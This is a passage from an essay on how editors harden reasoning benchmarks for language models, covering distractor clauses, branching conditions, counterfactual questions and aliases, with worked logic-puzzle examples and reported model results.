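The averages exaggerate the losses somewhat because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's lowest scores. Much of the last model's 80.6% loss comes from one tool-use benchmark, on which its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell from about 48 to 27, a loss of 45%.

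The losses also varied greatly between tasks and models. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by half on a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, from 70.2 to 35.2, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. On the same competition problems, gpt-oss-120b lost three points and DeepSeek-R1 lost almost 35.

It is also unclear how many of the hard negatives are fair. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that help with the answer, which removed 2.7% of the data, but this does not rule out distractors that give a reasonable reader grounds for a different answer. The audit of the No-Op clauses is a reason to check for this before attributing the whole loss in accuracy to bad reasoning.

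Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors by how similar the two texts were in meaning. As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right. Lee and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that more computation makes the results worse, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to examine distractors that they wrongly treat as useful.

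Longer reasoning may cause the failures, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of reasoning while keeping everything else the same. A confusing distractor could independently cause both the longer reasoning and the failures. A fairer test would use the same question and distractor with different limits on reasoning.

### The same number in a harmless clause

Adding a No-Op clause to a problem makes the text longer, introduces another number, and suggests something to do with that number. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these three changes. They rebuilt the No-Op set by having Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses for each template, then choosing by hand one that left the answer unchanged and was still plausible as a distractor.

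GSM-Filler contains a control for each No-Op clause. The control uses the same number in a context that suggests no calculation. In the kiwi problem, the No-Op clause is that five kiwis are smaller than average, and a filler clause might be that Oliver's basket has 5 stripes. Whichever version is shorter is padded with phrases such as "as noted" so that both have the same length. A stricter control has no digits, so the basket would have "some" stripes.

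The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, for models reasoning step by step. The last column is for problems with an extra clause that is relevant and requires one more operation.

| Model | Filler without digits | Filler with digits | No-Op clause | One more required operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

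The additional text accounts for about 1 point of Llama's 17.1-point drop in accuracy. Putting a number into that text accounts for about 4 more, and the clause's meaning accounts for the remaining 12. The other two models show the same pattern, but meaning accounts for an even larger share. A clause that the solver should ignore also lowered accuracy three to five times as much as one that adds a real step.

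The comparison isolates the effect of the clauses' meaning, which is not quite the same as the effect of distraction. Qu and Gomes checked that their clauses don't change the reference answer, but a clause plausible enough to distract may also be plausible enough for a sensible reader to act on. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from ambiguity. An audit of these clauses like the one in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* would show how much.

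Qu and Gomes then looked inside the models to find where the errors arise. They propose that a model solves a word problem in four stages, and they illustrate these stages with a problem from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and sells the rest for $2 each.

1. In schema abstraction, the model drops the story and keeps the quantities and how they are related.
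2. In operation planning, it settles on the calculation, (*x* − *y* − *z*) · *u*.
3. In operand binding, it fills in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) · 2.
4. In computation, it works out the answer, 18.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, which process the text in sequence. Qu and Gomes trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's internal values at each layer, at the position just before the answer. The classifiers could often identify the names and objects in the story up to layer 22, but not after. Using pairs of problems that differ by one operation, Qu and Gomes placed operation planning between layers 22 and 36. The numbers in the calculation became readable at layer 40, and the answer became readable gradually after that.

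To find the stage at which a No-Op clause causes errors, researchers took 346 pairs in which Llama answered the filler version correctly and the No-Op version wrongly. They ran the No-Op version while replacing the internal values for the problem's text at one layer with those from the filler version. Before layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had only a tenth of that effect, so the clause had already affected the rest of the computation. In pairs that differed only in their numbers, a similar replacement kept most of its effect until layer 39. This supports their view that the clause mainly leads the model to choose the wrong operations, rather than to misread the story or mix up the numbers.

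They also changed the strength of individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word's position to another. They identified 134 heads in the planning layers that, when attending to the clause, made the model less likely to start using it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads in other layers. But doubling the 163 heads that had made the model *more* likely to use the clause also corrected 33%, which would not happen if the two groups simply worked against each other.

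Switching off both groups of heads reduced accuracy to 2% on ordinary problems that the model normally solved. In a sample of the resulting failures, 91% had wrong or missing operations. This is good evidence that these heads help choose the operations, but the evidence about exactly how a distractor disrupts that choice is weaker.

### Numbers, resemblance or length?

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute distraction to models' habit of turning statements into operations. They observed that models often treat a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context. But models cannot be putting every number in the text into the calculation, because the same number lowered accuracy much less in a filler clause than in a No-Op clause. An extra number does lower accuracy on its own, by about 2 to 7 points in the three models Qu and Gomes tested.

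A distractor can also cause an error without its number entering the calculation. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The inserted sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. Code-davinci-002 correctly answered $48 to the original problem, but with the distractor added it multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria bought soap every month, and answered $96.

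Another explanation is that models give weight to whatever looks like the evidence they need. The effect of topic in GSM-IC supports this, as does Lee and colleagues' finding that hard negatives harmed every model they tested more than random text did. They also found that Qwen3-4B's attention to the distractor was far higher in the arithmetic problems it got wrong than in those it got right, though this doesn't establish which caused the other.

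A sentence on the same topic as the problem shares words with it but is also more likely to suggest a step in the solution, and either kind of resemblance could lower accuracy. The filler experiment points to the second, because the clauses were equal in number and length and differed mainly in whether they suggested a calculation. Qu and Gomes don't report how many words each kind of clause shared with the rest of the problem, so this evidence isn't conclusive. If the second explanation is right, an editor writing distractors should focus less on repeating keywords and more on adding facts that the solution seems to need.

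Length alone explains very little of the drop in accuracy on short problems. Adding a filler clause without digits lowered accuracy by at most one point in the three models, and Kazemi and colleagues had likewise found that much longer logical expressions did not cause problems for their reference model.

When distractors make a text longer, it is unclear whether the added length or the content lowers accuracy. An unrelated document lowered the average scores of the five larger models in *Lost in the Noise* by 8 to 25%. Resemblance to the question can hardly be the reason, but the document's new names, facts or topics might have interfered. GSM-DC has the same problem, since each added distractor lengthens the text and gives the model another quantity to rule out. Separating the effects of length and content would require neutral text of the same length as the distractors, which neither study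 included.

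## When do branching conditions force a solver to compare cases?

Adding branching conditions changes an item's worlds, unlike adding a distractor. The editor leaves something open, such as whether a person was present or a record was valid, and adds rules that link the alternatives to the rest of the item. *LLMEval-Logic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) requires the branches to constrain one another, so that solvers have to compare or recompute cases. Its planning prompt describes two failed versions of the edit. In one, most of the added rules don't affect the answer. In the other, each question depends on a single branch, so the solver never has to combine branches.

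Here is the archive item without the distractor. Cara's whereabouts are now open, and there is an alarm that may have been armed:

> Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cara opened the archive at 9 pm. That person was in the building at 9 pm and had a pass that counted as valid that evening. A pass counts as valid if and only if the day's log shows it as active or renewed. The log shows Ana's and Cara's passes as active and Ben's as lapsed. At 9 pm Ana and Ben were in the building. **Cara may or may not have been in the building, and the alarm may or may not have been armed. (B1) If the alarm was armed, Ana did not open the archive. (B2) If Cara was in the building, the alarm was armed.**

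Without B1 and B2, the item would allow six worlds. There are three combinations of opener and whereabouts, as before, and the alarm could be armed or off in each. The two rules remove four of the six:

| Opener | Cara | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | in | armed | breaks B1 |
| Ana | in | off | breaks B2 |
| Ana | out | armed | breaks B1 |
| Ana | out | off | fits both rules |
| Cara | in | armed | fits both rules |
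| Cara | in | off | breaks B2 |

Each impossible row breaks exactly one rule, so deleting either B1 or B2 brings back two worlds, for a total of four. Deleting both leaves all six possible.

The two remaining worlds differ in who opened the archive, whether Cara was in, and whether the alarm was armed, so a solver who learns any one of these facts can infer the other two. A solver who considers each separately learns only that the opener was Ana or Cara, that Cara was in or out, and that the alarm was armed or off. These possibilities combine into eight cases, six of which are impossible, including two in which Cara opened the archive while she was out.

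### Branches that only multiply

Suppose the editor also writes, "The corridor light may or may not have been on," and no rule mentions the light. The item now has four worlds, because the light could have been on or off in each of the previous two. Nothing about the opener has changed, and a solver can deal with the light separately.

Let *M*<sub>X</sub> be the set of combinations that one group of open quantities can take, and *M*<sub>Y</sub> the same for the remaining quantities. The two groups are independent when every combination in *M*<sub>X</sub> can occur with every combination in *M*<sub>Y</sub>. The number of worlds is then

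|*M*| = |*M*<sub>X</sub>| × |*M*<sub>Y</sub>|.

If *M* is smaller than this product, the groups are cross-constrained, and the solver has to settle them together. For the light and everything else, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which equals the number of worlds. For the opener and the alarm, the product is also 4, but only two of the four combinations occur.

The editor can link the light to the other branches by adding the rule "If the corridor light was on, the alarm was off." Three worlds remain, and if the light was on, Ana must have opened the archive.

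An editor could easily mistake the uncoupled light for a real branch, because it changes the answer to "How many worlds are there?" from two to four. But the solver only has to double the previous answer. Comparing the number of worlds with the product is a better check than seeing whether the answer changes.

### A generator that controls the coupling

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., ICML 2026) presents a generator that can produce both kinds of branch. It generates 2-SAT problems, in which each condition, or clause, requires at least one of two statements to be true. The solver must find truth values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. B1 (the alarm was off or Ana did not open the archive) and B2 (Cara was out or the alarm was armed) are clauses of this form.

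In one family of problems, *f* variables are free, and each of the others must equal a free variable or its opposite. Each choice of values for the free variables gives one solution, so there are 2<sup>*f*</sup> solutions. The generator can also put two copies of a problem side by side, with new names in the second. If the original has *k* solutions, the pair has *k*<sup>2</sup>, because any solution to one copy can be combined with any solution to the other, as with the uncoupled light.

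Models did significantly worse on a 50-clause problem doubled in this way than on the original 50 clauses, although the two copies had no effect on each other. Their results on the doubled problems did not differ significantly from those on problems with 100 distinct clauses, but with only ten problems in each setting, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Their written reasoning rarely showed that they had noticed the repetition. The drop from doubling shows that accuracy can fall when an editor adds independent branches, so a fall is poor evidence that the branches are coupled.

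The generator couples branches in its "bridge" problems. One part consists of clauses of the form "*p* or *p*′ is true", and another of clauses of the form "*q* or *q*′ is false". A single bridge clause connects the two parts by requiring that a particular *p* is false or a particular *q* is true. Es-sebbani and colleagues asked models whether each problem had a solution and, if so, to give one. These are the results for three of the seven models they tested, in percent:

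| Clauses | Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Correct yes/no answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 20 | Valid solution | 100.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 |
| 100 | Correct yes/no answer | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| 100 | Valid solution | 53.3 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| 200 | Correct yes/no answer | 73.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| 200 | Valid solution | 23.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

All the bridge problems have solutions, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on the first measure. Llama came close to doing this. It also answered "yes" to 88.3% of the problems that had no solution.

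The second measure is much more demanding, but it doesn't show that models struggled to compare cases either. A solver can make every variable in the first part true and every variable in the second part false, which satisfies every clause except the bridge. Making the bridge's *p* false then satisfies the bridge too. The other clauses stay satisfied because each one that contains this *p* also contains a second variable, which is still true. So the bridge reduces the number of solutions but hardly makes one harder to find. The models' trouble with 100 clauses probably comes more from reading and tracking a long list than from comparing cases. Es-sebbani and colleagues also found that moving the bridge elsewhere in the list had no significant effect.

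A fourth family does require the solver to follow the connections between clauses. Assuming a statement is true leads through a chain of clauses to the conclusion that it is false, and assuming it is false leads back to the conclusion that it is true, so the problem has no solution. On these problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 95.0% with 10 clauses to 40.0% with 100, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 98.3% to 76.7%. Length matters here too, since the text grows along with the chains.

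The wording also had a large effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues first wrote the clauses with fixed templates. When a language model rewrote each clause as a short narrative paragraph, accuracy fell by about 25 points on problems with a similar number of clauses. A check confirmed that the paragraphs preserved nearly all the clauses, so the drop was mostly due to the rewording.

### Which questions need the branches?

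A statement is load-bearing for a question if removing it changes the answer. In the archive item, whether B1 and B2 are load-bearing depends on the question:

| Question | Both rules | Without B1 | Without B2 | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have opened the archive? | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara |
| Who opened it if the alarm was armed? | Cara | Ana or Cara | Cara | Ana or Cara |
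| Who opened it if Cara was in the building? | Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara |
| How many worlds are there? | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The edit doesn't change the reasoning that the first question requires. The rules eliminate four of the six possible worlds, but both openers remain possible, and a solver who ignores the alarm still gets the right answer.

Answering the question about the armed alarm requires B1 but not B2. B1 excludes Ana, and Ben's pass had lapsed, so only Cara is left. The planning prompt in *LLMEval-Logic* describes this failure, in which a solver can answer a question by looking up one branch and ignoring the others.

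The third question needs both rules, but the solver still doesn't have to compare cases. If Cara was in the building, then by B2 the alarm was armed, and so by B1 Ana did not open the archive. Neither step leaves alternatives to consider. The need for both rules therefore shows that the solver must combine them, but not that it must compare cases.

The count does require this, unless the solver guesses. To reach two, the solver has to find both valid worlds and rule out the other four combinations. Asking for a list is stricter, because a solver who omits one valid world and includes an impossible one would have the right count but the wrong list. Both kinds of question need a closed candidate space.

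*LLMEval-Logic* also includes questions about whether a solution is unique and whether an alternative exists. These are meant to stop a model from settling for the first solution it finds, but how much search they need depends on the answer. In the archive item, the answer to "Is there only one possible world?" is "no", which a solver can establish by finding two worlds. If the answer were "yes", the solver would have to rule out every other world. A benchmark whose uniqueness questions mostly have the answer "no" would therefore require less search than it appears to, and the answers are also easy to guess.

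Questions that accept any valid solution require even less comparison of cases. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles in which five entities each take a different one of five values, with facts that rule out some pairings and leave two, four or six solutions. They told the models that any solution was acceptable and gave each model each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent solution made up 58 to 72% of a model's valid answers. It would have made up about 26% if the model had chosen among the six at random.

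The models could produce the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models found that solution 95 to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before.

Hou and Tang could often predict the solution a model favoured with a simple search procedure. The procedure starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values, tries values in the order the puzzle states them, backs up when stuck, and reports the first complete solution. On new puzzles, its solution matched the most frequent answer in 63 to 69% of cases for the three main models, compared with 21% for a random choice. Reversing the order of the values in the puzzle shifted the models' answers as predicted.

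The match describes only the models' outputs, not what they compute. A model might find all six solutions and still report the same one each time. But a benchmark maker cannot tell from a correct answer to such a question whether the model looked for other solutions. Pairs of the three main models also share a favourite solution on 63 to 81% of these puzzles, so if an editor checked the answer key with several models, the models might agree on one solution without any of them detecting that others exist.

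### Changing one fact

A counterfactual question changes one fact or rule and leaves the rest of the item unchanged. It can force the solver to work through the cases again, though some changes require much less work than others.

If Cara's pass had lapsed in the branching archive item, only one world would remain, in which Ana opened the archive, Cara was out of the building and the alarm was off. A solver who had already listed the two original worlds could cross out the one in which Cara opened the archive.

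Suppose instead that Ben's pass had been active. Ben becomes a possible opener, which adds three worlds for a total of five: Cara out with the alarm off, Cara out with the alarm armed, and Cara in with the alarm armed. The old list doesn't contain these new worlds, so the solver has to return to the rules. Someone who adds Ben to the list as one more case will answer three.

To make solvers recompute, an editor should therefore prefer changes that make excluded worlds possible again. There is some evidence that small models struggle to give up a conclusion when its support disappears. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) asked models a question, changed one premise, and asked again. As a control, some changes were irrelevant and left the correct answer unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the questions correctly before the change and 47% after it. It was always right when a new premise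 supported the conclusion, and always wrong when the change removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion.

The test is very small, with 30 questions for some models and 20 for others, and none of the models has more than about four billion parameters. Dhanda also scored each model on which of three labels it gave the highest probability, without letting it write out its reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did much better, at 95% before and 85% after. The experiment shows that a model can fail in this way but provides little evidence about current reasoning models.

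*LLMEval-Logic* compares how larger models do on two kinds of hardened sub-questions. Zhang and colleagues sorted all 938 by their wording into 252 counterfactual and 686 baseline ones. The table gives the accuracy of seven reasoning models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Baseline (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7 | 71.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 72.2 | 6.0 |
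| GPT-5.4 Pro | 70.8 | 62.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 70.9 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9 | 62.3 | 8.6 |
| Hy3 preview | 66.2 | 60.2 | 6.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 66.3 | 55.3 | 11.0 |

Every model scored 3.6 to 11.0 points lower on the counterfactual questions than on the baseline questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drop reflects only the burden of recomputing, because both kinds of question belong to the same items and share their style. This conclusion is too strong, because their prompt asks for counterfactual questions that preferably require a new solution space, a count or a check of uniqueness. If the counterfactual group contains more of these forms than the baseline group, it would be harder even without the change of facts. A closer comparison would use the same question before and after the change.

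The smaller drops are also within the range of chance. With groups of this size, the difference between them has a standard error of at least three points. All seven models lost accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions.

One of the printed failures suggests a different cause. In this item, the speaker is deciding whether to go to a class reunion, and there are three rules for going:

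1. A friend, Xiaomai, is definitely going.
2. Xiaomai is definitely not going, there is no important meeting the next day, and many old friends will attend.
3. The venue is close to home and there is no important meeting.

The evidence allows Xiaomai's status to be "definitely going", "definitely not going" or "unlocked", and it doesn't settle whether enough old friends will come. In the original version, an important meeting blocks the second and third rules. The counterfactual question cancels the meeting, and the solver must identify which sets of rules could then apply. The third rule now always applies, either alone, with the first rule or with the second, so the reference answer has three sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning all gave only the third rule by itself.

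Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure to recompute after the meeting's cancellation. But the same three models had made the same mistake on the previous question, where the meeting still stood. They took Xiaomai's status to be "unlocked" and missed the case in which she was definitely going. They dropped a branch before anyone changed a fact, and the counterfactual question inherited the omission. (It doesn't help that "unlocked" is a natural word for a status that the evidence leaves unsettled.)

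### Four harder axes

*HyperLogic*'s pipeline can make a problem harder along four axes, which have sixteen forms in total. All four make it difficult to solve the problem one part at a time.

A **core** is a set of rules that together force a conclusion or contradict a claim. It is **minimal** if the result no longer follows when any one rule is removed. In the archive item, B1 alone contradicts the claim "Ana opened the archive while the alarm was armed." Contradicting the claim "Ana opened the archive while Cara was in the building" requires both B1 and B2, because the claim could still be true under either rule alone.

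*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses a related measure for false claims about logic puzzles. For a set of clues *C* and a false claim *a*, the measure is the size of the smallest set of clues that refutes the claim:

min<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*) = min { |*S*| : *S* ⊆ *C*, and no world satisfies both *S* and *a* }.

The value is specific to the claim, so two questions about one puzzle can have very different values, as the two claims about Ana do. It counts clues rather than steps, and a solver may have to use one clue several times. To verify a value of *k*, one can check that every set of *k* − 1 clues leaves the claim possible. Smaller sets need no separate check, because removing clues can only make a claim easier to satisfy. The number of sets grows quickly, and for some of the puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the exhaustive check covered up to 11.6 million sets per item.

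In **global coupling**, one condition connects many choices. Suppose the archive has three sensors, each of which may have been armed, and the log records only that an even number were. Any two sensors can be in all four combinations of armed and unarmed, so checking the sensors in pairs reveals no restriction. But all three together have only four possible combinations instead of eight, because the first two determine the third.

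In problems with cyclic truth reference, whether one statement is true depends on others that depend on it in turn. Suppose Ana says that Ben's statement is false, Ben says that Cara's is false, and Cara says that Ana's and Ben's are both false. No statement is known to be true or false at the start, so the solver has to assume an answer for one and work out what follows. If Ben's statement is false, then Ana's and Cara's must be true. But Cara's can't be true, since Cara says that Ana's is false. If Ben's statement is true, the other two are false, and there is no contradiction.

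An item with **coupled state dimensions** describes a system by several properties, and rules limit which combinations can occur. One example is a hardened item in *LLMEval-Logic*, although it comes from the earlier benchmark. A laboratory controller has five properties: whether an alarm has gone off, a fingerprint check has passed, a password check has passed, the system is locked, and the system has started. A guard hears a beep that came either from the alarm or from a routine display update. The question is which combinations were possible a minute later.

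Five yes-or-no properties and two possible sources for the beep give 64 combinations, but only six are possible according to the reference answer. If the beep came from the alarm, there is one combination: the system is locked, both checks are void, and the system cannot have started. If the beep came from the display, the system is unlocked and can have started only if both checks have passed. That leaves five combinations: neither check passed, only the fingerprint check passed, only the password check passed, both passed but the system has not started, and both passed and the system has started.

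Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed only three combinations. They treated an old image on the display as evidence of the current state, an inference the item was designed to prevent. GPT-5.4 Pro gave all six and added a seventh, in which the alarm had gone off but the beep came from the display. The reference excludes this combination because no record indicates such an alarm. That exclusion is debatable, since the planning prompt for these items also includes an instruction for the editor to use missing observations as a source of uncertainty.

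### Incomplete lists

On HyperLogic-Base, 50 to 64% of each model's errors are in enumerating cases, and only 1 to 4% are about the scope of a counterfactual. The reunion item fits this pattern, since missing a case can lead to a wrong answer to a counterfactual question. *LLMEval-Logic* instead reports counterfactual recomputation as the largest source of failures on its hardened items. The two benchmarks contain different questions, and a mistake like the one about Xiaomai could go under either heading, so the disagreement may be mostly about labels.

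The share of errors that involve lists also doesn't show whether lists are harder for models. If most questions require a list, most errors will probably involve lists, even if models handle them as well as anything else. One would need the error rate for each kind of question. Error rates by answer size are more informative, and in *HyperLogic* they differ between the two leading models and the rest, so a single figure for all models would hide how answer size affects either group.

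LogiHard, which Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, developed, tests completeness in another way. It starts with a multiple-choice question that has four options and one correct answer. The four options become numbered statements, and a program combines them with "and", "or" and "not" to make new options. If statement III was the correct answer, the new options might be:

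- Only III is correct.
- II or III is correct.
- I is not correct.
- Only I is correct.
- III is not correct.
- None of the statements is correct.

The solver has to select every true option, which here means the first three. The program computes the new answer key from the old one, so the new key is correct whenever the old one was.

This changes the required operation without adding any branches. The solver still evaluates every option under one set of truth values, with III true and the other statements false. A solver who has found the original answer doesn't need to look at the passage again. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised the original answer can do no better than guess. But the four statements are still in the question, so a model that recognises the correct one can work out the rest.

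LogiHard does show what happens when solvers have to give a complete set. Across twelve models, accuracy was 31.2% on questions with one correct option and 12.4% on those with two or more. In 58.3% of responses, the model stopped after one or two correct options, although its written reasoning had recognised others. Liu and colleagues also examined 408 failures and found mistakes in translating statements into a set of options in 90% of them. Mistakes about the statements themselves occurred in 21%. (Some failures included both.)

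The difficulty of the options may explain part of the gap between 31.2% and 12.4%. The simplest questions use only options of the form "only III is correct". Exactly one such option can be true, so the questions with several correct answers contain more "or" and "not". Also, "II or III is correct" is logically true when III is correct, but a test-taker who knows that III is the answer might reasonably reject it as too vague.

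People seem to have coped with the format. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84.0% on the original questions and 79.5% on the new ones. The best model, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored 38.3% on the new ones. The human and model scores are not directly comparable, because the volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, while an adaptive test chose each model's questions based on its earlier answers. Still, a 41-point gap is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. The gap would be easier to interpret if the models had answered the volunteers' 30 questions with the same instructions.

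## What do aliases for the same entity add?

An alias edit gives an entity a second name, so the statement a solver needs may not use the name that appears in the question. Unlike a branching condition, it adds no unresolved possibilities. *HyperLogic* includes aliases among its hardening operators, and the second name can be an abbreviation, a descriptive phrase or any other expression for the same thing.

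The planning prompt in *LLMEval-Logic* requires every name to refer to exactly one entity, and the background text to establish which name belongs to which entity before the questions rely on it. It also requires at least one question that can't be answered correctly without working out who or what an alias refers to.

Let *h*(*w*) be the entity that a name refers to in world *w*. The name refers to exactly one entity, and so is an alias, if *h*(*w*) is the same for every *w* in the candidate space *M*. In the branching archive item, "the person who opened the archive" refers to Ana in one world and Cara in the other, so it is not an alias for either.

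### The holder of pass 4

Here is the branching item with an alias for Ana. The changes are in bold:

> Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cara opened the archive at 9 pm. That person was in the building at 9 pm and had a pass that counted as valid that evening. A pass counts as valid if and only if the day's log shows it as active or renewed. The log shows Ana's and Cara's passes as active and Ben's as lapsed. **Exactly one of the three holds pass 4. The roster shows that Ana holds pass 4.** At 9 pm Ana and Ben were in the building. Cara may or may not have been in the building, and the alarm may or may not have been armed. (B1) If the alarm was armed, **the holder of pass 4** did not open the archive. (B2) If Cara was in the building, the alarm was armed.

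Once the solver replaces "the holder of pass 4" with "Ana", B1 is the same rule as before. The item still has the same two worlds.

The alias does block a shortcut. Suppose the question is "Could Ana have opened the archive while the alarm was armed?" In the earlier version, B1 repeats most of the question's words and answers it outright, so a solver could find the answer by searching for a sentence with both "Ana" and "alarm". No sentence in the new version contains both words, so the solver has to link Ana to pass 4 using the roster, and pass 4 to the alarm using B1.

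To see which questions depend on the roster, an editor can delete the roster line or change it. Suppose the editor deletes it but keeps the sentence saying that exactly one of the three holds pass 4. If the holder is Ana, the original two worlds remain. If it is Ben, B1 has no effect, because his lapsed pass already excludes him, and four combinations of opener, whereabouts and alarm are possible. If it is Cara, three are possible. The three cases overlap, so there are four different combinations in all. (The number of worlds is nine, because a world now also has to specify who holds pass 4.)

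If the roster instead gives pass 4 to Cara, three combinations remain, and Ana opened the archive in all of them. Cara could have opened it only if she was in the building, but then the alarm was armed, and B1 now excludes her.

| Question | Ana holds pass 4 | Roster line deleted | Cara holds pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Ana have opened the archive while the alarm was armed? | No | Yes | Yes |
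| Who opened it if the alarm was armed? | Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana |
| Who could have opened the archive? | Ana or Cara | Ana or Cara | Ana |
| How many combinations are there? | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Swapping the holder exposes solvers that ignored the roster. A solver that treats B1 as a rule about Ana, perhaps because it has seen the earlier version of the item, would answer "Cara" to the second question whatever the roster shows. A solver that skips B1 because it fails to identify whom the rule concerns would answer "Ana or Cara" to the third question. Both answers are correct for the original roster and wrong after the swap.

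Deleting the roster line would not have revealed the second of these solvers, because the answer to the third question in the original version is the same with or without the line. In the swapped version, the answer depends on the roster. An editor who includes both versions in a benchmark therefore has a better chance of catching a solver that guesses, although a guesser could still get both right by luck.

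### Names that are not useful aliases

The planning prompt in *LLMEval-Logic* lists three false forms of the alias edit. The first is a synonym swap, such as writing "records room" in one sentence and "archive" in the next. This only rewords the question, and it can make it ambiguous, because a careful reader may wonder whether the two names refer to different rooms.

The second false form puts the translation in brackets beside the alias. If B1 reads "the holder of pass 4 (Ana) did not open the archive", the solver can ignore the description, and a search for "Ana" and "alarm" works again. Putting a roster line immediately before B1 would be only slightly better.

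The third is a name that nobody can resolve. If B1 referred to "the senior archivist" and the text never identified that person, solvers would have to guess, and the reference answer would depend on the editor's guess.

An item can still use an ambiguous name if the text lists its possible referents. In one hardened item in *LLMEval-Logic*, the names "Jiaqi" and "A-Lei" could each refer to either of two people. These names are branches rather than aliases, because the solver has to consider both readings of each. If no rule linked the two names, there would be four cases. Similarly, in the archive item without its roster line, "the holder of pass 4" could be any of three people, and the solver can list what follows in each case.

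Descriptions cause a further problem in counterfactual questions. Suppose the original roster stands and a question begins, "If Cara had held pass 4 instead". B1 could then restrict Cara, the new holder, or still restrict Ana, whom the phrase referred to in the text. The first reading is more natural and allows three combinations, while the second allows two. A proper name wouldn't create this ambiguity, so an editor who combines descriptive aliases with counterfactuals should state which reading applies.

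### Changed reasoning or heavier reading?

Whether a valid alias counts as a structural edit is debatable. The alias doesn't change the size of the candidate space or the operations the questions require, so under the three-part test it can qualify only by changing the reasoning path.

One argument that aliases add reasoning is that they enlarge the minimal cores. Before the edit, B1 alone contradicted the claim "Ana opened the archive while the alarm was armed." After the edit, B1 leaves open that someone else holds pass 4, so contradicting the claim also takes the roster line. The core for "Ana opened the archive while Cara was in the building" grows from two statements to three. A logic solver can confirm both changes. Swapping in a synonym would leave the cores unchanged.

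The opposing argument is that these counts depend on how someone translates the text into logic. A translator could treat the roster line as a definition and write "Ana" wherever the text has "the holder of pass 4". The rules and cores would then be identical to the original ones. A person could likewise write Ana's name above the phrase and then solve the original item. *LLMEval-Logic* similarly describes aliases as making entities harder to track without changing the logic. On this view, the extra work is part of reading the item and ends before the reasoning starts.

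The second argument is weaker when the text fixes the mapping indirectly. Suppose the editor replaces the roster line with three facts: each of the three people holds one pass, Ben holds pass 2, and Cara holds pass 7. Since one of them holds pass 4, it must be Ana. This is clearly an inference, though a short one, and the item still has the same two worlds.

Whether aliases are suitable also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. *HyperLogic* gives contract review as one use of logical reasoning. A contract may define "the Supplier" on its first page and use the term for the next forty pages, so keeping track of names is part of the task. Aliases are less suitable for a benchmark of how well models compare cases, since a model that excels at this could still fail by looking up the wrong holder.

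It seems fair to call an alias structural when a question's answer depends on knowing which entity the alias refers to. If a plain roster gives that mapping, though, the alias adds only a lookup, so the solver has one more step to take but no new alternatives to consider.

### Renaming throughout is a different edit

Researchers have tested models more often on renaming than on aliases. Renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs, so each entity still has exactly one name. An alias edit gives the same entity at least two names, which the solver has to connect. If Ana became "Zorblat" throughout the archive item, the solver would lose a familiar name but wouldn't have to connect two names to one entity.

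Renaming can show whether a model relies on familiar content. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, applied it to the Einstein and Zebra puzzles, two famous logic puzzles whose solutions are on many websites. In each puzzle, the solver uses clues to place five items from each of five categories, such as people, pets and drinks, in a grid. Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols, replaced some or all of the content, and wrote the clues out again in uniform sentences, keeping the logical structure the same.

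They made two kinds of replacement. The first swapped anywhere from one to all five categories, for example hobbies for drinks. The second kept the categories but replaced every item with another of the same type, such as azure for yellow. They scored models on the share of grid cells filled correctly. Placing each category's items at random would give an average score of 0.2.

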